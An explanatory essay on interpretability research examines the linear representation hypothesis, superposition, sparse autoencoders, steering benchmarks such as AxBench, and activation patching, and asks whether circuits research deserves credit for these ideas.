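Steering needs much less than the general theory. Let h be the activation at some layer and let f(h) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-odds that the model's next word is polite. The gradient ∇f(h) lists how quickly f changes as each entry of h changes. For a small strength α,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α v · ∇f(h)

Adding v therefore makes the model more polite on an input whenever v · ∇f(h) is positive. The next table uses the politeness vector from the first toy case, v = (3, 4), and four invented prompts.

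| Prompt | Gradient ∇f(h) | v · ∇f(h) | Effect of adding v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.1) | 1.6 | More polite |
| B | (−0.2, 0.5) | 1.4 | More polite |
| C | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.7 | More polite |
| D | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.7 | Less polite |

The model has no single politeness direction here. The gradients for B and C are more than 90 degrees apart, so the change that would help one most would hurt the other. Yet v works on both because it is within 90 degrees of each gradient. Steering is reliable only if v meets that condition on nearly all the inputs that matter. Kim and colleagues measured the share of inputs on which a concept vector meets this condition, which would be 75% in this table.

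This is weaker than the claim that every concept is a direction, since it concerns only one behaviour. It also doesn't require v to be the direction the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the same approximation and point out that adding anything the later layers ignore to v leaves the output unchanged. Many different vectors should then steer equally well. They computed vectors for five traits by difference in means and by PCA, and the vectors from the two methods gave similar trait scores even when they pointed in quite different directions. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect. Braun's thesis offers firmer support, because seven ways of wording the training prompts produced distinct vectors for the same behaviour that performed about equally well.

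The modest version of the hypothesis still helps explain why a difference in means from a few dozen prompts also works on new ones. Politeness, for example, may correspond roughly to a direction that the later layers process in much the same way each time.

In practice, steering is often inconsistent. Azizi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daniel Tan and colleagues in which steering vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. Braun found that steering is more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples lie far apart along the vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats linearity as something to measure for each concept and layer rather than assuming that the hypothesis holds everywhere.

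The approximation also becomes less accurate as α grows, because the gradient changes along the way. The next term in the expansion is proportional to α². If that term were −0.4α² for prompt A, the total effect would be 1.6α − 0.4α², which peaks at α = 2, falls to zero at α = 4 and is negative after that. A vector that has the right effect at low strength can therefore have the wrong one at high strength. Azizi and colleagues measured this kind of curvature in real models and found it much greater along some directions than others.

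### Curved and nonlinear representations

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are represented linearly, from a strong form, that all of them are. Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak form, but that no number of successful examples would establish the strong one. He also doubts that everything a network can do depends on an explicit feature. A chess program might move knights correctly because of many small habits that add up to the rule, without representing the rule anywhere. It might have no "knight rule" direction, although some vector could still make it more likely to move a knight.

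Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and do the same for the months. When the researchers moved a model's activation around the circle, its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed as predicted, so the model uses the circle to answer them.

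If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, moving three days forward is a rotation, which adding a fixed steering vector cannot reproduce for every day. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0), Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43), and the vector from Monday to Thursday is about (−1.90, 0.43). Adding that vector to Friday should give Monday, but it gives about (−2.80, 0), which is far outside the circle and on the opposite side from Monday.

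Olah accepts circular features but thinks they threaten only part of the hypothesis. In his 2024 update, he admits that the formula from 2022 combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear. By linear, he means that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling up. A circle can meet both conditions, with each day of the week as its own direction. Olah considers this kind of linearity the more important claim, and says that circuits researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" without it.

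Recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, also provide a counterexample to this version. Róbert Csordás and colleagues showed in 2024 that some small ones store a token's position in the size of a vector. Scaling up such a vector changes which position it represents, whereas on Olah's account it should only make the same feature stronger. The result disproves a claim about all networks, but these networks were learning to repeat short sequences, and it doesn't show that large language models do the same. Lee and colleagues list other exceptions in language models, including numbers whose representations lie along a spiral. They also cite work that found no linear form for relations that rarely appear in the training data, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

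Several groups have responded by steering along curves. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through the averages. Then they moved the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the model's answer went from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. It also sometimes predicted words that were not days, according to *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company Goodfire.

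Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two methods by adding up, over the whole path, how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model normally produces. A lower total is better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same two points and differ only in between. The straight path therefore works equally well for someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". The curve matters for intermediate values, such as an age between 36 and 91. Fitting it also requires a list of ordered values, which exists for ages but has no obvious equivalent for honesty.

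Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the problem extends beyond calendars. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports that steering a model's estimate of a numerical average along a straight line pushed its predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer. *Curveball Steering* studied a more typical steering target, a model's willingness to accept correction. It found that different regions of the activation space need different steering directions, and that a curved method did better than a linear one in some cases. The gradients in the table of four prompts vary in the same way. A single fixed vector is therefore a compromise, and how well it works depends on the behaviour.

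### The four premises

The modest claim, that some concepts correspond roughly to directions, makes premise 1 true in one of its two meanings. Steering with a fixed vector works only where the model responds to that vector consistently, and it usually does so because the concept is roughly linear. The bold claim, that every feature is a single direction, does not make premise 1 true. The circular representation of weekdays is evidence against the bold claim, but it doesn't affect whether a refusal vector works.

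Premise 2 has the opposite problem. Circuits research can reasonably claim credit for the bold version, though even that had forerunners. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a 1986 work by Paul Smolensky for it, alongside Elhage and colleagues. The modest version was in use by 2013, as Olah himself acknowledges. So for this idea, the argument for shared credit does switch from the modest claim to the bold one.

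Premise 3 is harder to judge because later writers tend to cite both traditions together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), for example, credits the hypothesis to Mikolov and colleagues, to Sanjeev Arora and colleagues' 2016 work on word vectors, and to Olah and colleagues. The spread of the hypothesis's name offers little support to defenders of circuits research, because most of it came after activation addition and representation engineering appeared in 2023. But counting uses of the name can miss people who adopted the idea without it.

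The Othello exchange is a more promising route. Kenneth Li also led the 2023 work on steering models towards truthful answers, and Nanda's result may have encouraged him to use linear directions there. But Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had already worked with Kim on concept activation vectors, so Li could have got the idea of concept directions from his own collaborator.

Premise 4 is the least convincing for this idea. Before the Circuits thread began in 2020, researchers had already added concept directions to word vectors, removed them to change a system's behaviour, and tested whether they affected the output of a deep network. Training also seems to favour such directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a mathematical account in which learning to predict the next token by gradient descent pushes concepts towards linear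 form. If that is right, anyone who trained a linear probe on a large language model could have found the pattern, and many people outside circuits research were training such probes.

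## Superposition

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Superposition is the most closely associated of the four ideas with circuits research. Circuits researchers took it up to explain neurons like the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

### Polysemantic neurons and distributed representations

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and a representation is distributed if it spreads each feature over many neurons. Both can occur without superposition. In the first toy case, politeness lies along (0.6, 0.8) and formality along (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, so the neurons are polysemantic and the representation is distributed. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a probe can read each feature without interference from the other. Adding a third feature,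 enthusiasm, along (1, 0) creates superposition, because the model then represents three features in two dimensions. One unit of enthusiasm raises the politeness score by 0.6 and the formality score by 0.8.

The term "distributed representation" is also ambiguous. Olah (2023) explains this in *Distributed Representations* with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons that are either on or off represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A code with one neuron for each object needs 16 neurons, while a code with one for each shape and one for each colour needs eight. Four neurons are enough if every object has its own pattern of on and off, because 2⁴ = 16. People call both of the smaller codes distributed, but Olah calls the eight-neuron code composition and the four-neuron code superposition.

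The four-neuron code saves space, but its patterns can interfere with each other. If a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, switching on both patterns gives 0111, which stands for some other object. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

### Five features in two dimensions

Five vectors of length 1 can be spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. If a researcher steers by adding one unit along the first direction, the readings along all five directions change.

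| Feature | Direction | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 |

A network can filter out this interference. If it subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, feature 1's reading becomes 0.69 and the others become zero. The function that replaces negative numbers with zero, called a ReLU, is a standard part of neural networks.

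The filter fails when features 1 and 3 are present together. Their readings are only 0.19 each, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The filter therefore keeps only feature 2, which is absent. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, a feature that is present will be alone about 81% of the time, compared with 6% if each is present half the time.

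Real models have far more dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. Adding one unit along one of them changes the reading along the other by about 0.016, up or down. The change grows in proportion to the steering strength, so adding 50 units would typically change each of the other readings by about 0.8. Learned directions aren't random, and some may overlap much more.

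### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training alone leads a network to store features this way. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they invented some. Each input is a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

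h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature, and b is a list of adjustable offsets, like the −0.31 above. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by the importance I of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A network without a ReLU always learned the five most important features and ignored the other 15. A network with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. It first stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and later in more complicated arrangements. A network given two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, arranged the features in a pentagon.

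Storing another feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference to those it overlaps with. Without a ReLU, this interference always adds more error than storing the feature removes. With a ReLU, negative overlaps cause no error when only one feature is present, and a small negative offset removes the interference from small positive overlaps. Sparsity helps because it makes inputs with several features rare. With two features and one dimension, for example, increasing sparsity makes the best solution jump from storing one feature to storing both in opposite directions.

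Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that could compute absolute values while their features were in superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The experiment shows that superposition occurs in small networks with invented, sparse features, but it doesn't measure how much occurs in a language model. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings would carry over, and expected the neat geometry to be partly a quirk of the toy model. The Redwood researchers found that the conditions for superposition varied considerably depending on which function replaced the ReLU.

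### Earlier versions of the idea

The 2022 paper says that superposition "isn't a novel idea". Hinton wrote about distributed representations in 1984, although Elhage and colleagues suspect that some influential early work on the subject was mainly about what Olah calls composition. Neuroscientists, including Bruno Olshausen and David Field in the 1990s, had developed sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions, possibly more than there are dimensions, such that each data point is the sum of just a few. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had studied when a long list of mostly zeros can be recovered from a much shorter one.

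The closest precedent came from research on word vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked how a single vector for "tie" can cover an article of clothing, a drawn match and a physical act. Their answer was that the senses lie in "linear superposition":

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing) + α₂v(match) + α₃v(act)

They proved, for a simplified model of how text arises, that each weight equals the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. To test this, they merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia into made-up words, trained new vectors, and compared these with the mixtures the theory predicted. For one standard type of word vector, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was 0.91 with ten merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. They also used sparse coding to extract about 2,000 directions for topics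 such as clothing, far more than the few hundred dimensions word vectors usually have.

Arora and colleagues therefore had overlapping directions, sparsity and a method for recovering the directions four years before the Circuits thread began. Elhage and colleagues call Arora's work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. Their own main advance, in 2022, was an experiment in which they knew the true features and could watch whether training made them overlap or left some out, whereas in the earlier experiment with merged words, the mixing was already in the text. Premise 2 of the argument for shared credit, that the idea came from circuits research, is therefore true of the demonstration and the theory of when superposition occurs, but not of the basic idea.

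### Does steering need superposition?

A researcher can compute a difference in means without knowing how many other features the model stores. Zou and colleagues cited the 2022 paper only for a point that Hinton's paper also supported. Premise 1 is therefore false if "needs" means that the inventors of steering had to think of superposition first.

Circuits research needs the idea of superposition much more than steering research does, since steering a model towards politeness takes only one good direction. Explaining a whole network requires a list of its features, and superposition makes that list hard to produce because the features don't match the neurons. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list would one day let researchers show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes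 a related problem, interference between a network's weights, as a central obstacle to explaining circuits in general rather than one prompt at a time.

Superposition offers an explanation for steering's side effects, because a steering vector also changes features whose directions overlap with it. If overlap is the cause, reversing the vector should reverse the side effect, at least at low strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. Weak steering sometimes improved a model's performance on unrelated tests, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement.

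This is not strong evidence for superposition, because a flawed steering vector would have the same effect. If the polite prompts also happen to be longer than the rude ones, the difference in means will include a length component, even if the model represents politeness and length along perpendicular directions. Matching the prompts for length would solve that problem, but it would not remove an overlap between the directions themselves.

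### Sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, sparse coding is a natural way to look for them, and Elhage and colleagues proposed applying it to a trained network's activations. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. That paper appeared in October 2023, the same month as *Representation Engineering* and two months after Turner and colleagues' work on activation addition, so neither depended on it. SAEs are older than all three papers, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute them to lecture notes by Andrew Ng from 2011.

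An SAE turns an activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = σ(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + c

The function σ sets small entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the offsets a and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries that are not zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the pentagon example, PCA could return at most two directions, because the plane has only two dimensions, while an SAE with five entries in z could in principle find all five.

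An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find, so its features have to be labeled afterward, usually by another language model that reads the texts that activate each one. The list of features may also be incomplete. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

To steer with feature k, a researcher sets its entry in z to a chosen value α, rebuilds the activation and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except feature k cancels out, which leaves

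x(new) = x + (α − zₖ)dₖ

where dₖ is the feature's direction. This is activation addition, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. For steering, the SAE's contribution is the direction, and the practical question is whether that direction works better than one from a simpler method.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to answer questions like this. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested two layers in each. For every concept, they prepared 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The tasks can be odd. In an example from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the instruction is to list minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling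 and casinos.

In the detection task, each method had to recognise texts that contain the concept. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, the model answered ten ordinary instructions for each concept at 14 different strengths. The researchers used half the instructions to choose the strength and the other half for the final score. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (c), addressed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

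3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
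| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did worse than the difference in means at both tasks. But LAT, the method from *Representation Engineering*, steered even worse than SAEs, so the results aren't evidence that Zou and colleagues' method is better than tools from circuits research. They also aren't a fair test of LAT as originally used, because Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, while Zou and colleagues often paired opposite instructions.

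Methods that detect a concept well also did not always steer well. Using labelled data to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but didn't help with steering, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both tasks. It was the only steering method that came close to fine-tuning.

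Because the concepts are taken from SAE labels, the SAEs' scores depend on the quality of those labels. If a label describes a feature wrongly, the SAE steers towards one concept but is scored for another. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result.

### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. (Belinkov also complained that representation engineering had neglected earlier work.) Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly affect what the model writes, and few do both. To find the second kind, the team worked out which words a feature's direction should promote, amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model became to produce one of those words. A feature for "hair" scored 0.81 and steered the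 model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. A feature for "primary" scored almost zero, and at high strength it made the model repeat the word "school".

They then reran AxBench's steering task on the 9B model, keeping only features that scored at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
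| SAE, rerun with selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it doesn't come from selection. At layer 31, the rerun with all features already showed about three-quarters of the gain. Arad and colleagues used different instructions and a different judge from AxBench. They also averaged each rating over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer first. Suppose a concept has two fluent answers, one that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction, and one that follows the instruction but doesn't express the concept. AxBench gives both zero, but averaging first gives the pair 1.2. The fairest comparison is between the two reruns, where selection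 raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. These figures cover only the concepts whose features passed the test, so they are less useful to someone who needs to steer towards a concept whose features failed.

Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the labels instead. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a given tag. On several of the site's forums, SAEs with these labels steered the 9B model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Dropping Arad and colleagues' test from the procedure made only a modest difference. However, the tags were simpler concepts than AxBench's, and prompting also did better on them and still outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does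 than for products.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. An SAE can split one concept across several features, and the study found that features pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe steered about equally well. In this case, the linear probe, a much older tool than the SAE, helps to find the SAE's useful features.

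### The newest comparison

Yang and colleagues' October 2026 study compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and adds eleven measures of side effects, including effects on mathematics, factual knowledge, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. No activation steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects on average. A-PSR, a recent method that learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token, raised the 9B model's concept rating by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

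SAEs again did poorly. On the smaller model, the difference in means improved the overall score by at least 0.1, but neither of the two SAE methods did. Yang and colleagues required that improvement before comparing a method further across languages. They didn't try selecting features by their effect on the output, so their results don't refute Arad and colleagues' argument.

A model could store its features in superposition even if SAEs recover them badly, so these results are not evidence against the idea. But SAEs, the main tool built on it, have not yet given steering a clear advantage over older methods, except that they supply thousands of directions without needing examples of each concept. The steering methods with the best trade-offs were generally those that learn from examples of the desired output. Yang and colleagues suggest that this training gives them feedback about the task,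 which neither an SAE nor a difference in means receives. If so, a more accurate list of a model's features would not by itself make steering much better.

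## Activation patching

Circuits researchers rely heavily on activation patching, in which they copy some of a model's activations from a run on one input into a run on another and see how the output changes. Like steering, patching alters activations while the model is running, so it looks like a natural precursor.

### Copying an activation between two prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model continues with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one place, such as the residual stream at a middle layer, with the one saved from the Louvre run. The later layers then run as usual.

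To measure the effect, the researcher can use the log-odds of "Paris" over "Rome". Suppose this is 6 for the Louvre prompt, −4 for the Colosseum prompt and 1 for the patched run. The patch then produces this share of the full difference:

(patched − Colosseum) / (Louvre − Colosseum) = (1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.5

Copying that one activation moves the model halfway from one answer to the other. Repeating the experiment at every layer and token shows where the information about the landmark affects the answer.

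The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching between them cannot find the components that handle English or questions of location in general. To find where the model represents the language of the prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

The direction of copying matters too. Suppose a model gets a task right on one prompt and wrong on another. Copying a component's activation from the successful run into the failed one tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying it from the failed run into the successful one tests whether the component is necessary for the right answer.

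| The model succeeds if | Copy A into the failed run | Copy A into the successful run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both work | Still fails | Now fails |
| A or B works | Now succeeds | Still succeeds |

Real models contain both arrangements. Some attention heads act as backups that take over when another head stops working, which makes that other head look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost component's effect.

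*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. The effect a patch measures includes interactions with the rest of the model, so ranking components by their separate effects can miss some and exaggerate others.

### Causal mediation and interchange interventions

Patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a method for working out how a cause produces its effect. Judea Pearl, whose 2001 paper supplied the definitions, gave the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

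Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated parts of a language model like the aspirin. They studied gender bias in several versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

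13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". This is activation patching, although they did not use that name.

In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. On the prompts about professions, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. But the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while changing every neuron at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that the neurons reinforce one another. Part of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio, because ratios multiply. If ten neurons each doubled the ratio, their separate effects of 1 would add up to 10, but their joint effect would be 1,023.

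In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Their network, a version of Google's BERT, predicted whether one sentence follows from another. "Dancing" implies "moving", but "not moving" implies "not dancing", so a simple algorithm can find the relation between the two words and reverse it if the sentence contains "not". If the network stores the relation between the words at some location, swapping the activations there between two examples should change its answer as the algorithm predicts.

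They tried about 7 million swaps at one location, covering every pair of their 2,678 examples. In four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, the network behaved as the algorithm predicted. The expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples arising by chance was less than one 100-millionth. The largest group is under 4% of the data, so the result shows only that the network follows the algorithm on some of the data. The search was incomplete, so larger groups may exist.

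*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this test into a general method. Its example is a network that adds three numbers. If the network stores the sum of the first two at some location, running it on 1, 2 and 3 while copying in that location's value from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. When the network's outputs match an algorithm's for every such swap, the algorithm is a "causal abstraction" of the network, meaning an accurate simplified account of how it works.

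The papers by Vig's and Geiger's teams both appeared in April 2020, a month after the Circuits thread began. The thread's opening article was about an image network. Geiger's team cited Vig's paper but no circuits research. Circuits researchers intervened on networks in other ways, such as setting activations to zero, but the idea of swapping activations between two inputs came from elsewhere.

### Causal tracing and path patching

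In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues made the method much better known with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which used it to investigate where a model stores facts. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the activations for the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from answering correctly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single activation from the first run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They called this causal tracing.

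Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention parts for 1.6. The team concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and developed a way to change a fact by editing the weights of one feed-forward part.

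Meng and colleagues credited the approach to Pearl and to Vig and colleagues. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both the Vig and Meng papers.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) brought patching into a full circuits study in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Ordinary patching could not separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads, so they developed path patching, in which a copied activation reaches only the later components that the researcher chooses.

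The researchers started from the output and worked backwards. When they copied in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, three heads in the last layers stood out for their direct contribution to the right answer. These heads attend to the earlier names and copy one of them. Patching the paths into those heads revealed others that steer their attention away from "John", and tracing further back led to heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. The full account covers 26 attention heads. It still failed the most demanding of the team's own tests, partly because of backup heads.

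This work had the aims of circuits research. The team took the idea of a circuit from Olah and colleagues, but their circuits were made of whole attention heads instead of features. They presented path patching as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method.

Also in 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, including Ryan Greenblatt, introduced causal scrubbing, which tests a whole proposed circuit at once. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the researcher first specifies what each component of the circuit computes. Components outside the circuit receive activations from random inputs. A component inside the circuit receives activations from other inputs on which it supposedly computes the same value. For example, a head that supposedly records the position of the repeated name could receive activations from a sentence with different names in the same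 positions. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

### How circuits research came to get the credit

Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed activation patching to Meng and colleagues, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig's and Geiger's teams had used it two years earlier. The guide presented patching to newcomers as part of the mechanistic toolkit, even though it classed Meng and colleagues' paper as not mechanistic and so didn't strictly credit circuits research with the method.

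Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe what made this easy. Many introductions to the field start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Until mid-2023, most work in the mechanistic interpretability community appeared on blogs and forums that many language researchers didn't follow, while the earlier papers came from academic language research. The method's many names also made its history harder to trace, because someone searching for "activation patching" could easily miss papers on interchange interventions or causal mediation.

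Circuits researchers acknowledged patching's origins. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, calls patching a variant of causal mediation analysis and cites Pearl and Vig's team. Heimersheim and Nanda list both older names for it. Readers probably came to associate patching with circuits research because circuits researchers used it so often. In November 2026, *PatchLens*, a project to adapt interpretability tools for non-experts, still presented patching as a mechanistic interpretability technique, though it cited causal mediation analysis.

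### Patching as addition

Let h_A and h_B be the activations that prompts A and B produce at the same place in a model. Replacing h_B with h_A is the same as adding their difference:

h_A = h_B + 1 × (h_A − h_B)

The right-hand side has the form of activation addition, with a steering vector of h_A − h_B and a strength of 1. To get from here to ordinary steering, the researcher averages the difference over many pairs, chooses a different strength and adds the result to new inputs:

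v = average of (h_A − h_B)

h(new) = h + αv

Here are two invented pairs of polite and rude prompts.

| | Polite | Rude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (5, 5) | (0, 2) | (5, 3) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 6) | (2, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Average | (4, 5.5) | (1, 1.5) | (3, 4) |

Patching the first rude prompt adds (5, 3), which reproduces the polite activation exactly, including any differences between the two prompts besides politeness. Steering adds the average difference, (3, 4). Differences specific to one pair tend to cancel in the average, leaving what the pairs have in common. Steering changes an unrelated prompt's activation from (1, 0) to (4, 4) at strength 1 and to (7, 8) at strength 2.

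Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors fall between patching and steering. They use a new difference for every input, as patching does, but at an adjustable strength.

Averaging and rescaling change what the experiment can show. A patch inserts an activation that the model produced on some input, while steering can produce activations that no input would. Suppose one entry of the activation is zero on every input. Patching that entry replaces zero with zero and has no effect. Adding 5 to it could change the output dramatically, although the model never normally uses the entry. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that successful patching implies an ability to control the model, but that successful steering doesn't reveal how the model reasons.

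The identity means that the same software can do both jobs, and that someone who understands patching could easily work out steering. It isn't evidence that anyone did so, because any change to a vector amounts to adding something to it. Setting an activation to zero is the same as adding −h, and Meng and colleagues added their noise directly. If the identity were enough to prove that steering came from patching, it would also prove that steering came from every earlier experiment that altered an activation.

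### From interchange interventions to learned steering

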